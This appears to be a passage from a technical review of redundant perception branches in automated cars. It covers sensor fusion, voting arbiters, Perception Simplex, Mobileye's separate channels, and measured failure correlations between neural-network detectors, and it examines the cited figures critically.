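The comparisons by Sakaridis and Leta used fixed sets of images. There is little evidence on cars that switch between perception networks as the light or weather changes, and the closest experiments differ from the day-and-night design in important ways.

*ROSE-Drive* (2026) coordinates several complete driving models at run time and defines the conditions under which one hands over to another. It turns their detections and the lidar data into a shared description of the surroundings, which is one way to preserve tracks. But two of its models, AutoMoT and TransFuser++, use perception components from the same pretrained checkpoint, so they may well make the same perception errors, which makes a handover between them a poor test of a redundancy branch.

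More numbers are available for multi-version machine learning, which runs several models on the same task and compares their answers. The idea comes from software engineering, where several versions of a program perform the same function. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) proposes this type of architecture to limit the impact of wrong outputs. Unlike in the day-and-night design, all the versions contribute to every decision, and the system needs no monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

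Wen and colleagues trained three networks with different architectures on the same set of German traffic signs. The networks classified 96.0%, 92.1% and 93.0% of the 12,630 test images correctly. On average, two networks shared 37% of the less accurate one's errors.

Wen and colleagues used these figures to calculate a reliability of 97.7% for two healthy networks and 98.9% for a majority vote among three. The two-network figure counts only shared errors as failures, because the system produces no output when the networks disagree. With the same error rate and overlap, two networks would disagree on about 8% of the images. A car could skip one frame and try again, but it can't drive for long without an output.

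The reliability figure for three networks looks too high. Given the reported accuracies and overlap, at least two of the networks must have both been wrong on at least 2.6% of the images. Wen and colleagues count a majority vote as wrong whenever two networks are wrong, so its reliability can't be above 97.4%. That is still better than the best single network's 96.0%, but the improvement is modest for three times as many networks.

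Most of their study concerns faults and attacks. They damaged one weight in each network, which reduced accuracy to between 75% and 77%, and modelled a system that restarts its modules every 300 seconds. With these restarts, the calculated reliability was 92.0% for one network, 96.7% for two and 95.3% for three. Two networks did better than three because they could withhold an answer. A restart can repair a damaged weight, but in fog the restarted network would make the same mistakes as before. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) also focuses on adversarial attacks. These studies support using several networks against damage and attacks, but they provide little evidence about branches trained on different data.

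### Inputs that no branch has learned

All these designs depend on the developers knowing which conditions to collect data for. If a new type of vehicle is missing from both the day and night images, both networks will probably get it wrong. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives an example of a shared failure in a test with a partly hidden object. As the car approached, a group of perception models assigned the correct detection an average probability at or near zero for a substantial distance. The models disagreed widely between about 26 and 11 metres away, a stretch that a car covers in 1.1 seconds at the test speed of 30 mph.

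Extra branches can make the system more likely to trust a wrong output, because the arbiter needs only one monitor to classify an input as in-domain. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of the inputs that are novel to every branch, and the monitors err independently. The system then accepts 10% of these inputs with one branch, 19% with two and 34% with four. To keep the total at 10% with four branches, each monitor could miss only about 2.6%, and the stricter thresholds this requires would cause more false alarms.

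## Can a different sensor take over, and what settles a disagreement?

If thick fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, the missing information has to come from another kind of sensor. Automated cars mostly use three. A camera records the brightness and colour of the light from each direction, and software has to infer distances from the image. A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time the echoes take to return. A radar does this with radio waves, and the change in the echo's frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching or moving away. Their weaknesses differ:

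| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Depends on headlights and street lights | Little effect, because it supplies its own light | No effect |
| Glare | Can wash out part of the image | Some noise in direct sun | No effect |
| Fog | Low contrast, short range | Short range, false echoes from droplets | Little effect |
| Heavy rain | Blurred image, drops on the lens | Weaker echoes, false echoes from spray | Somewhat shorter range |
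| Smoke | Hides what lies behind it | Short range, false echoes | Little effect |

Lidar is therefore a good substitute for a camera at night but not in fog. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a lidar's range shrinks tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. This rule of thumb probably exaggerates the loss, because it treats absorption and scattering in the air as the only limit on range, when echoes also weaken with the square of the distance, even in clear air. With both effects included, a lidar that reaches 75 metres in clear air reaches about 18 metres in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. A person could make out a large dark object at 50 metres in that fog, so a good camera might well have a longer range than the lidar.

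Radar copes with fog much better than a camera but provides less detail. An error of one degree in direction misplaces a car 100 metres away by 1.7 metres, about half a lane. Radar also cannot detect the colour of a traffic light or read a sign. If the camera fails, a radar branch could keep the car's distance from the vehicle ahead and, with a stored map to show the lane, brake to a stop, but it could not safely take the car across the next junction with traffic lights.

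Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020), in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, call this "incomplete redundancy". Each sensor contributes part of the information, and the developers have to show that the parts together meet the safety requirement in changing conditions. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that a capability can also remain available overall but become insufficient in one region around the vehicle. A car whose only working radar faces forward could brake for a lorry ahead but could not check the neighbouring lane before pulling over to the hard shoulder.

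### One fused network or several separate ones

Developers can combine sensors in two ways. In early fusion, a single network receives the data from all the sensors, or features extracted from it, and outputs one list of objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, which outputs a separate list, and other software combines the lists.

Early fusion can make better use of weak evidence. A distant pedestrian may cover only a few pixels and reflect only two laser pulses. Two separate networks might both miss the pedestrian, while a joint network could detect them from the combined data. But a joint network has only one output, so if the monitor flags it, the arbiter has nothing to switch to. With late fusion, the arbiter can discard the camera's list and still have a complete list from the radar.

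A fused network may also perform poorly when it loses one of its sensors. Many recent designs convert camera and lidar features into a shared bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. According to *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), these designs become much less accurate when data from either sensor are missing, corrupted or noisy. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) covered one sensor at a time in a well-known network of this type. Detection dropped significantly without lidar, but a clean lidar signal largely made up for a covered camera.

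Training can reduce this dependence. *MambaFusion* (2026) switched sensors off at random during training, with a probability of 0.15, and then tested the network with one type of sensor missing. The results below show how much of its normal score the network kept. Mean average precision is a standard score for object detection, and the nuScenes detection score also accounts for errors in properties such as position, size and speed.

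| Missing sensor | Mean average precision kept | nuScenes detection score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 85.2% | 87.9% |
| Lidar | 67.3% | 79.7% |

Average scores cannot establish *MambaFusion*'s conclusion that the system preserves essential safety margins, because they give a missed pedestrian directly ahead of the car no more weight than one across the street. A dead sensor is also a fairly easy case, because the network was trained on similar empty inputs. In fog, by contrast, a lidar returns echoes from droplets, which the network may mistake for real objects.

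Other designs deal with corrupted data. *SARFusion* (2026) estimates how reliable each sensor is in the current scene and then selects a camera, lidar or fused branch for each object. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) trains separate sub-networks for corrupted lidar data, corrupted camera data and corruption in both. Both designs contain branches of a sort, but a learned component decides how to use them, and a kind of corruption missing from its training data could mislead it.

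A network like *MambaFusion* could serve as its own backup if the arbiter blanked the camera input and used the lidar-only result. But the arbiter would first need evidence that the camera was at fault, and a flag on the fused output does not identify the faulty sensor. Both results would also come from the same network weights, so they could share errors.

### Rules for settling a disagreement

Suppose the camera, lidar and radar each have their own network, and only the radar reports an obstacle ahead. It could be a broken-down car that the camera missed in the glare, or a metal drain cover. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driving technology company Mobileye, calls failing to detect a real obstacle a "miss" and detecting one that isn't there a "ghost". The arbiter's rule determines which error is more likely.

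The most cautious rule is to brake if any branch reports an obstacle. Alternatively, the arbiter can require at least k of the n branches to agree. As an example, suppose a car encounters 1,000 real obstacles and 100,000 harmless objects, such as bridges and drain covers. Each branch misses 1% of the obstacles and mistakes 0.1% of the harmless objects for obstacles. If the errors are independent, the expected results are:

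| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Missed obstacles | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| The only branch it has | 10 | 100 |
| Any of three branches | 0.001 | 300 |
| At least two of three | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All three | 30 | 0.0001 |

The "any branch" rule nearly eliminates missed obstacles but triples needless braking. Mobileye also gave a threefold increase at CES 2025, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*. Needless braking is also dangerous, because the car behind may not stop in time. Requiring two of three branches to agree reduces both kinds of error. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022), which models how long sensors and processors keep working, also favours two of three. Requiring all three gave the lowest reliability, and a system that accepts any single sensor cannot use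 the others to check it.

Voting could also make testing much easier. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) starts from a target of one dangerous perception error per billion hours. To demonstrate this directly, developers would need about two billion hours of driving without a failure. With two-of-three voting and independent errors, each sensor could make about 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours, a rate that developers can check in roughly 1,000 hours of testing. The requirement for each sensor is looser because two sensors would have to be wrong within the same half second for the vote to fail.

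If the sensors always failed together, each would have to meet the original target alone. Berk and colleagues expect only weak dependence between sensors that work on different physical principles, but call for more research. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found a failure correlation close to 0.60 even between its most diverse networks. Failures were still correlated when the networks received data from different simplified sensors.

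The vote also depends on all three sensors working. Berk and colleagues mention that a camera may perform poorly at night and that dirt may impair a lidar. Suppose darkness disables the camera and the arbiter still requires two votes. A miss by either remaining sensor would then hide an obstacle. At the error rate above, this would happen about three times per 1,000 hours, or three million times the target rate. If the arbiter accepted a single vote, misses would be extremely rare again, but the car would brake needlessly about once every 320 hours. The monitors should therefore determine which branches may vote, and the arbiter should adjust the number of votes it requires.

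The day-and-night design's rule is to use the branch whose monitor has not raised a flag, so the system does not need a vote. This works in fog if the camera's monitor raises a flag and the radar's does not. But it does not help with the drain cover on a clear day, when both inputs are in-domain and the branches still disagree. If only one branch is unflagged, the system has no independent check on that branch's output.

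With two branches, the arbiter can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which branch is wrong. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor for this situation and tested it on a model car in a laboratory. The monitor compares the camera's and the lidar's object lists within a region that depends on the car's speed and steering angle, and requires both sensors to detect the objects there consistently. If they don't, the car should respond in a way that is safe whichever sensor is right, for example by slowing down while it collects more frames.

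Comparing two lists of detections is harder than counting votes, because the arbiter has to determine which detections refer to the same object. If the radar places a cyclist 1.7 metres to the left of where the camera does, the arbiter may treat the cyclist as two objects with one vote each, and could then discard both under a two-of-three rule. Berk and colleagues leave this spatial problem out of their calculation.

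*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares complete driving channels by their predicted risk of collision instead of counting votes. In simulations with errors in both of the first two channels, adding a third channel kept the car driving in more situations, even though the third channel had its own limitations. In one test, a version with two channels braked to make room for a merging vehicle and then continued with its normal driving function. A comparison system that enforced safe distances could not continue when an object stayed in front of the car, and braked at 8 m/s², close to a full emergency stop.

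### Perception Simplex

The Simplex pattern comes from control engineering. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler one, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, takes over if the complex controller puts the system at risk. Bansal and colleagues apply this idea to obstacle detection. Their "mission layer" is Baidu's Apollo 5.0 driving software, including its neural networks, and their "safety layer" uses Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm that contains no neural network.

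The safety layer has a much easier task than the mission layer. It only needs the obstacle's distance and the line on the road that the car must not cross. It does not need to distinguish a pedestrian from a lorry, because the car must avoid both.

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so each horizontal direction produces a column of points. The algorithm treats the lowest point as part of the road and calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and at the back of a car it rises to about 90 degrees. A change of more than 10 degrees marks the start of an obstacle.

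Because the method uses only geometry, Bansal and colleagues can calculate how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. With the 64-beam lidar on Waymo's recording vehicles, this minimum height is below 0.5 metres at every distance up to 75 metres.

The safety layer then checks each obstacle as follows:

1. If the mission layer has also detected the obstacle, the safety layer does nothing.
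2. If it has not, the safety layer calculates whether the car and the obstacle could occupy the same place within the time the car needs to stop.
3. If they could, it brakes.

The safety layer releases the brakes as soon as the mission layer detects the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. Once the network has detected the deer, the safety layer no longer intervenes, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving might cause a worse collision with another vehicle.

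The guarantee applies only below a certain speed. If a is the car's deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping, then a car travelling at speed v needs D = vL + v²/(2a). Solving for v gives the speed limit:

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For their simulated car, with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues obtain a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, which implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but its beams have gaps between them, so the model guarantees that the algorithm will detect the back of a saloon car, assumed to be 0.75 metres high, only within about 21 metres. To travel at 100 km/h, the car would need guaranteed detection at about 52 metres.

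The speed limit also depends on the road surface. If a wet road allows braking at only 4 m/s², the limit drops to about 47 km/h. Computing time matters less. The longest times that Bansal and colleagues measured for the safety layer's components add up to 48 milliseconds, nearly five times the assumed delay. A delay that long would lower the limit only to 17.4 m/s (about 63 km/h).

The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo vehicles. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counting each obstacle once per frame. An automatic check confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 of these to inaccurate labels, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. They concluded that it had missed no obstacles. The result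 is encouraging, but the test covered only good weather, included many frames of the same objects, and did not count false alarms.

In the simulation, a car approached a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and from starting distances of 10 to 100 metres. The researchers removed the vehicle from the network's output and let the safety layer respond. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start. Above that speed, the car with the safety layer had more collisions. Only three of the eight speeds were below the 17.71 m/s limit, so the test provides limited evidence about the guaranteed range.

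The guarantee applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a car crossing the road. It also assumes that every laser beam that hits something solid returns a usable echo, which is not true in fog or smoke, or with some very reflective or transparent surfaces. The height calculation covers only the separation of obstacles from the ground. Later steps remove noise, and the proof does not rule out that they also remove a real obstacle.

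Perception Simplex can detect one dangerous type of error in the primary branch and stop the car, but it cannot drive the car to its destination.

### Mobileye's separate channels

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says that a vehicle with two separate perception channels can keep driving if one fails, while a fused system would have to stop immediately. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives with cameras alone and one that drives with radar and lidar alone. The production system combines the two channels, each of which builds a complete model of the surroundings. The company says that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel, compared with hundreds of millions of hours for a system with early fusion.

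The saving in test hours depends on the channels failing independently, as in the calculation by Berk and colleagues, and *True Redundancy* gives no measured failure rates. The claim that the car can continue is also limited, because neither radar nor lidar detects the colour of a traffic light. The second channel would need to get the colour from a camera, which would make the channels less separate, or from a signal that the traffic light transmits.

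Two channels that disagree also cannot form a majority, and even three can only vote on yes-or-no questions. If one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average of their paths leads straight into the obstacle. For such cases, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose three roles in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The "primary" estimates, for example, where the lane is. The "guardian" checks whether that estimate is valid, and if it is not, the car uses the estimate from the "fallback". In the terms used for other systems, the guardian is a monitor and the fallback is a redundancy branch.

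The result is wrong only if at least two of the three parts fail, as in a two-of-three vote. If each part fails independently with probability 1%, the probability of that is about 0.03%. But nothing in the scheme checks the fallback. If the guardian rejects a camera's output in dense fog, the car may switch to a lidar fallback that is equally unreliable.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue that a single fused network learns less from its sensors than separate networks do. In their example, three sensors each have an error rate of ε. Two are easy to learn from, and the third, which represents the camera, is hard. Separate networks with a majority vote reach an error of the order of ε². A joint network quickly learns the easy sensors and then stays at an error of ε for a long time, because it makes few mistakes from which it could learn to use the camera. The example is artificial and again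 assumes independent errors. BEVFusion and *MambaFusion* rely heavily on lidar, which is consistent with the example, but lidar's accurate distances could explain that reliance just as well.

Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, objects in MacSurfer's *Car safety* that combining systems adds new ways to fail. Merging lidar and camera data takes a lot of code, and more code means more chances for bugs. A bug in that code, or in any arbiter between the channels, can affect the car even when both channels are working, and testing the channels separately would not reveal it.

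This objection also supports using cameras alone, because a camera-only car needs no code to settle disagreements between a camera and a radar. Cameras are also cheap, and road signs, lane markings and traffic lights are designed for human sight. Mobileye describes Tesla as the main example of this approach, with one network that handles the whole driving task. Mobileye accepts that cameras cost less but argues that relying on them alone makes it harder to achieve long periods without failure. Mobileye is a competitor, and its evidence is weak. It cites public data that showed only gradual progress in a 2024 version of Tesla's software, but those data don't show whether radar or lidar would have prevented the errors.

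Mobileye's own camera channel can drive a car, so the two companies mainly disagree about whether a car without an attentive driver needs another type of sensor. In fog, all the cameras lose range together. Once the fog is too thick even for a network trained on foggy images, a camera-only car has to enter an emergency mode and rely on the same impaired cameras while it stops. Developers could make the car slow down as visibility falls, as a careful human driver would. That works if the fog thickens gradually, but low sun at the end of a tunnel can blind a camera within a second.

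## How much does a second branch help if both fail together?

A second branch helps only on frames where the first branch is wrong and the second is right. Majority voting between sensors and Mobileye's reduction in test hours both depend on branches failing independently. If the branches fail together, adding the second may make the car hardly any safer.

### The probability of a joint failure

Suppose each of two branches is wrong on a frame with probability p. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability p². The failure correlation ρ measures the excess over that value, divided by the variance p(1 − p) of a single branch's errors:

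ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for the joint failure gives

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ p² + ρp

where the approximation holds for small p. For branches that are each wrong on one frame in a thousand (p = 0.001), the results are:

| Failure correlation ρ | Joint failures per million frames | Improvement over one branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91-fold |
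| 0.25 | 251 | 4-fold |
| 0.58 | 580 | 1.7-fold |
| 1 | 1,000 | None |

Here a correlation of 0.01, which would count as negligible in most fields, makes joint failures 11 times as frequent as they would be with independent errors. Once ρ is much larger than p, the term ρp dominates the joint failure rate. Halving each branch's error rate then only halves the joint failures, whereas it would quarter them if the errors were independent.

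Dividing the joint probability by p gives the chance that one branch is wrong when the other is, which is p + ρ(1 − p). For small p this is roughly p + ρ, and if p is also much smaller than ρ, it is roughly ρ. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) uses this reading to explain why very reliable sensors are so sensitive to correlation. In its invented example, three identical sensors each make one dangerous error per 10 million hours, and the system follows the majority. With independent errors, the majority is wrong about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ times per hour. With ρ = 0.00001, the rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹², seven million times higher. The increase is so large because a sensor's chance of an error in any one 0.05-second measurement cycle is only about one in 700 billion, but when one sensor errs, the chance that a second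 errs in the same cycle is about one in 100,000. The majority is still far more reliable than one sensor, but by a much smaller margin than if errors were independent.

The formula counts two wrong outputs as a joint failure even if they differ. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out that it also matters whether the failures are identical. If one network classifies a 30 km/h sign as 60 and another classifies it as 80, an arbiter that compares them can at least detect a problem. If both miss a pedestrian, their outputs match and the comparison reveals no error.

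### Why separately built branches fail together

In the 1980s, software engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, so that a majority vote would remove most errors. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of one program that programmers at two universities had written from the same specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, as Ganssle recounts on his blog, and many failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem their programmers had solved.

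Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe the program versions as individually extremely reliable, but more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that critics made inaccurate statements about what the experimenters had done.

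The result was surprising because redundancy had worked well for hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains the difference. Hardware parts wear out, and two seldom do so at the same moment. A design fault is there from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, and the same input may also trigger a fault in the other version.

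Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a mathematical reason in 1985. In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. The average of θ over all inputs is p. Two separately developed versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of camera frames are hard, and that each network is wrong on 10% of those and never on the rest, so p = 0.001 for each. If the networks fail independently on any given frame, both are wrong on 1% of the hard frames. That is 100 of every million frames overall, a hundred times p². Despite the independence on each frame, the failure correlation across all frames is about 0.1.

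Different inputs are hard for different sensors. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to that case in 1989, replacing the variance with the covariance between two difficulty functions. Fog, for example, is hard for a camera and easy for radar, and a metal drain cover is the reverse. If most hard inputs are like these, the covariance is negative and the branches fail together less often than independent ones would, but some inputs, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, are hard for every sensor on the car.

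Branches can also fail together because they share parts. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well when, for example, sunlight blinds the camera and the radar keeps measuring distances, but it breaks down for calibration faults. A car uses the position and angle of each sensor to place all detections on one map, so an error in these values shifts objects while every sensor still appears healthy. Faults can also combine, as when bad weather coincides with a worn or slightly displaced sensor. The symptoms may then look like ordinary clutter, and a detector designed for single faults may miss them.

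Networks that use different sensors can still have the same faults. If annotators rarely labelled people in wheelchairs, a camera network and a lidar network trained on those labels may both learn to ignore wheelchair users. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps* therefore extends diversity beyond the channels to the development teams, tools and testing methods.

Even a single branch can rely on its errors being independent. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein divide the road ahead into 15 cells and suppose each has a 20% chance of showing a false obstacle. A car that reacts to one occupied cell would see an obstacle on an empty road 96.5% of the time. If relevant obstacles always cover at least six cells, the car can react only when at least six are occupied, which reduces false alarms to 6.1%. But this calculation assumes the cells are independent. If all 15 were wrong together,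 either rule would give a false alarm 20% of the time. Fränzle and Hein expect neighbouring cells to be dependent and leave that case to future work.

### Measured correlations between small networks

Hanno Gottschalk, Matthias Rottmann and Maida Saltagic measured how far neural networks depart from independence in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They used EMNIST, a set of small images of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained pairs of simple networks and varied three things: the training images, the architecture, and the method for choosing the starting weights. They ran each combination ten times. Four of the eight combinations show the pattern:

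| What differs between the two networks | EMNIST: correlation | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR10: correlation | CIFAR10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Training on separate images lowered the correlation, which gives some support for training redundancy branches on different data, but the networks were also less accurate. The drop in accuracy is odd, because Gottschalk and colleagues report giving every network half of the available images to keep the comparison fair.

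Training the networks on separate images makes their errors less correlated, but it also makes the networks less accurate, which cancels the benefit. With the EMNIST figures, the formula gives about 6.5% of letters on which both networks are wrong, whether or not they share training images. On CIFAR10, joint errors rise from about 22% to 26% when the training images are separate.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the dependence through training. They penalized each network for giving a high probability to a wrong class that the other had chosen. A moderate penalty reduced the EMNIST correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. The strongest penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from more than 91% to about 72%. Even with no correlation, two networks that were each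 about 72% accurate would both be wrong on 7.8% of the letters, compared with 6.5% for the ordinary pairs.

Adding more networks did not solve the problem. Five networks, each trained normally and about 91% accurate, were all wrong on 4% of the letters. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only about six letters in a million. At least three of the five were right on 92% of the letters, which is barely better than one network. With independent errors, that figure would have been more than 99%.

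*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which studies programs written by language models, measures this shortfall with "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the gain expected if failures were independent that a majority vote actually achieves. For the five letter-reading networks, it is roughly an eighth, though the published accuracies are rounded too coarsely to give a precise value.

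Giving the networks different inputs helped more than training them on different images. In another experiment, five networks each received a view of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five were wrong on 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. The individual networks were only 70% to 82% accurate, so these results are only roughly comparable with those on EMNIST. The extra penalty no longer helped in this experiment.

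These are toy tasks. Five views of one digit differ much less than light and radio waves do, so the errors of a camera and a radar might well be less correlated. They might also be more correlated, because a van can hide an object from both sensors, while nothing hides the digits. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results do not carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar.

### Camera and lidar detectors on real roads

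Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide figures for real sensors. They ran a camera detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar detector, TransFusion-L, on the validation scenes of nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, and noted which of the two found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera 8.6%, only the lidar 22.4%, and neither 31.2%. These shares and the corresponding ones for each distance band imply the following rates:

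| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Lidar misses, if the camera has missed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 28% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 46% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 57% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 76% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 58% | 0.40 |

The lidar missed more than half of the objects that the camera had missed. Distance explains part of this, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect. But the two sensors' misses are still positively correlated within every distance band. Even within ten metres, the lidar was nearly twice as likely to miss an object if the camera had missed it. A car at 50 km/h needs more than ten metres to stop.

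The benefit also varies with the object. The camera found about 30% of the traffic cones that the lidar missed, but only 10% of the trucks. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to size. A small object returns few laser pulses, while the camera may still have enough pixels to recognise it.

The miss rates overstate the danger. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the predicted box overlapped the true one enough when seen from above, so a pedestrian placed a metre too far away could count as missed. This test is harder to meet for small objects and for cameras, which have to infer distance. Many of the objects were also far away or partly hidden, and a car has several frames in which to find them. The correlations could differ for another pair of detectors. The figures also leave out radar and do not separate clear weather from rain.

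No voting rule can recover an object that every branch has missed. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) bound the share of objects that a vote can get right. The upper bound is the share that at least one detector gets right, and the lower bound is the share that all detectors get right. If one considers only missed objects, the nuScenes figures give an upper bound of 68.8% and a lower bound of 37.8%. An early-fusion network could exceed the upper bound by combining evidence too weak for either detector alone, but it would not provide two separate branches.

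Nagao and Machida count errors object by object because a count by image hides how much the detectors' errors overlap. Suppose one detector finds a person and a bicycle, another finds only the person, and both miss a dog. Counting by image, both detectors have failed and the second seems useless, even though at least one detector was right about two of the three objects. Their experiments use a driving simulator, with different detection models and several cameras on one vehicle.

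### Why low correlation is hard to prove

Independence would make a car's perception much easier to test as well as safer. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much driving a direct proof of safety would take. Their starting point is German traffic in 2019, with about one death per 250 million kilometres. Their best case then runs as follows:

1. The automated car should be ten times safer than a human driver, and perception may cause half of the remaining deaths. This allows one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres.
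2. To show with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than once in N kilometres, a car has to drive about 3N kilometres without one. Here that is 15 billion kilometres.
3. With one labelled frame every ten metres, the test set contains 1.5 trillion frames. At their lowest estimate of 0.775 euros per frame, labelling alone would cost 1.16 trillion euros.

The calculation assumes that perception with two independent branches fails only if both branches fail within the same kilometre. Each branch may then fail as often as once in about 71,000 kilometres, because 71,000 squared is about 5 billion. Developers can demonstrate this rate with about 260,000 kilometres of test data per branch, or 52 million frames in total, which is a large but feasible amount.

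At a correlation of ρ = 0.01, most of the saving disappears. The joint failure rate is then about a hundredth of a single branch's rate, so each branch must fail no more than once in 50 million kilometres, and the test set grows to about 37 billion frames. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations at least ten times as high.

Developers would also have to prove that ρ is as low as they claim. Since ρ is roughly the chance that one branch fails when the other does, showing that it is at most 0.01 takes about 300 failures of one branch during which the other keeps working. At one failure per 50 million kilometres, that takes 15 billion kilometres, the same distance as the direct test. Aiming for a lower ρ would not shorten this distance, because each branch could be allowed to fail more often, but developers would need to observe proportionally more failures. Gottschalk and colleagues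 reach the same result with a formal test of the correlation, which needs about z²/p_tol trials, where p_tol is the tolerable failure rate of the whole system and z² is about 3 or 4 at 95% confidence.

Berk and colleagues found the same pattern in the hours of test driving needed to demonstrate safety. To show that a single sensor makes fewer than one dangerous error in 10 million hours, developers need 19.2 million hours without an error. For a majority vote among three independent sensors, 40 hours per sensor would be enough. With a correlation of 0.0001 between their errors, each sensor would need about 5,900 hours. They expect that demonstrating such a low correlation would take additional test drives, but do not say how many.

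The argument predates automated driving. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. They also thought the subjective arguments for independence were too weak to make it an axiom.

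Two branches can still make a car considerably safer, even if nobody can prove by how much. Evidence can also come from outside road tests, and Gottschalk and colleagues mention two sources. One is simulated images, which developers can produce in any quantity but which differ from real ones. The other is comparison with a stronger network, where disagreements could stand in for labelled errors. But the stronger network may share errors with the one under test, just as two branches may share errors with each other.

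### The second branch's errors after a flag

A system that switches branches uses the second one only after the monitor flags a frame, so the second branch's benefit depends on how often it is wrong on flagged frames. This error rate can vary widely for the same average correlation ρ, because ρ does not account for which frames the monitor flags.

Suppose each of two branches is wrong on 1,000 frames in a million, and both are wrong on 250 of them (ρ = 0.25). The monitor detects 500 of the first branch's errors and raises no false alarms. If all 250 shared errors are among those the monitor missed, the second branch is right on every flagged frame, and the system makes 500 errors. If all 250 are among the flagged frames, the second branch is wrong on half of them, and the system makes 750 errors.

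Fog could easily produce the second case for a camera and a lidar, because fog that triggers the camera's monitor also weakens the lidar. Flags caused by fog should be much less of a problem if the second branch uses radar.

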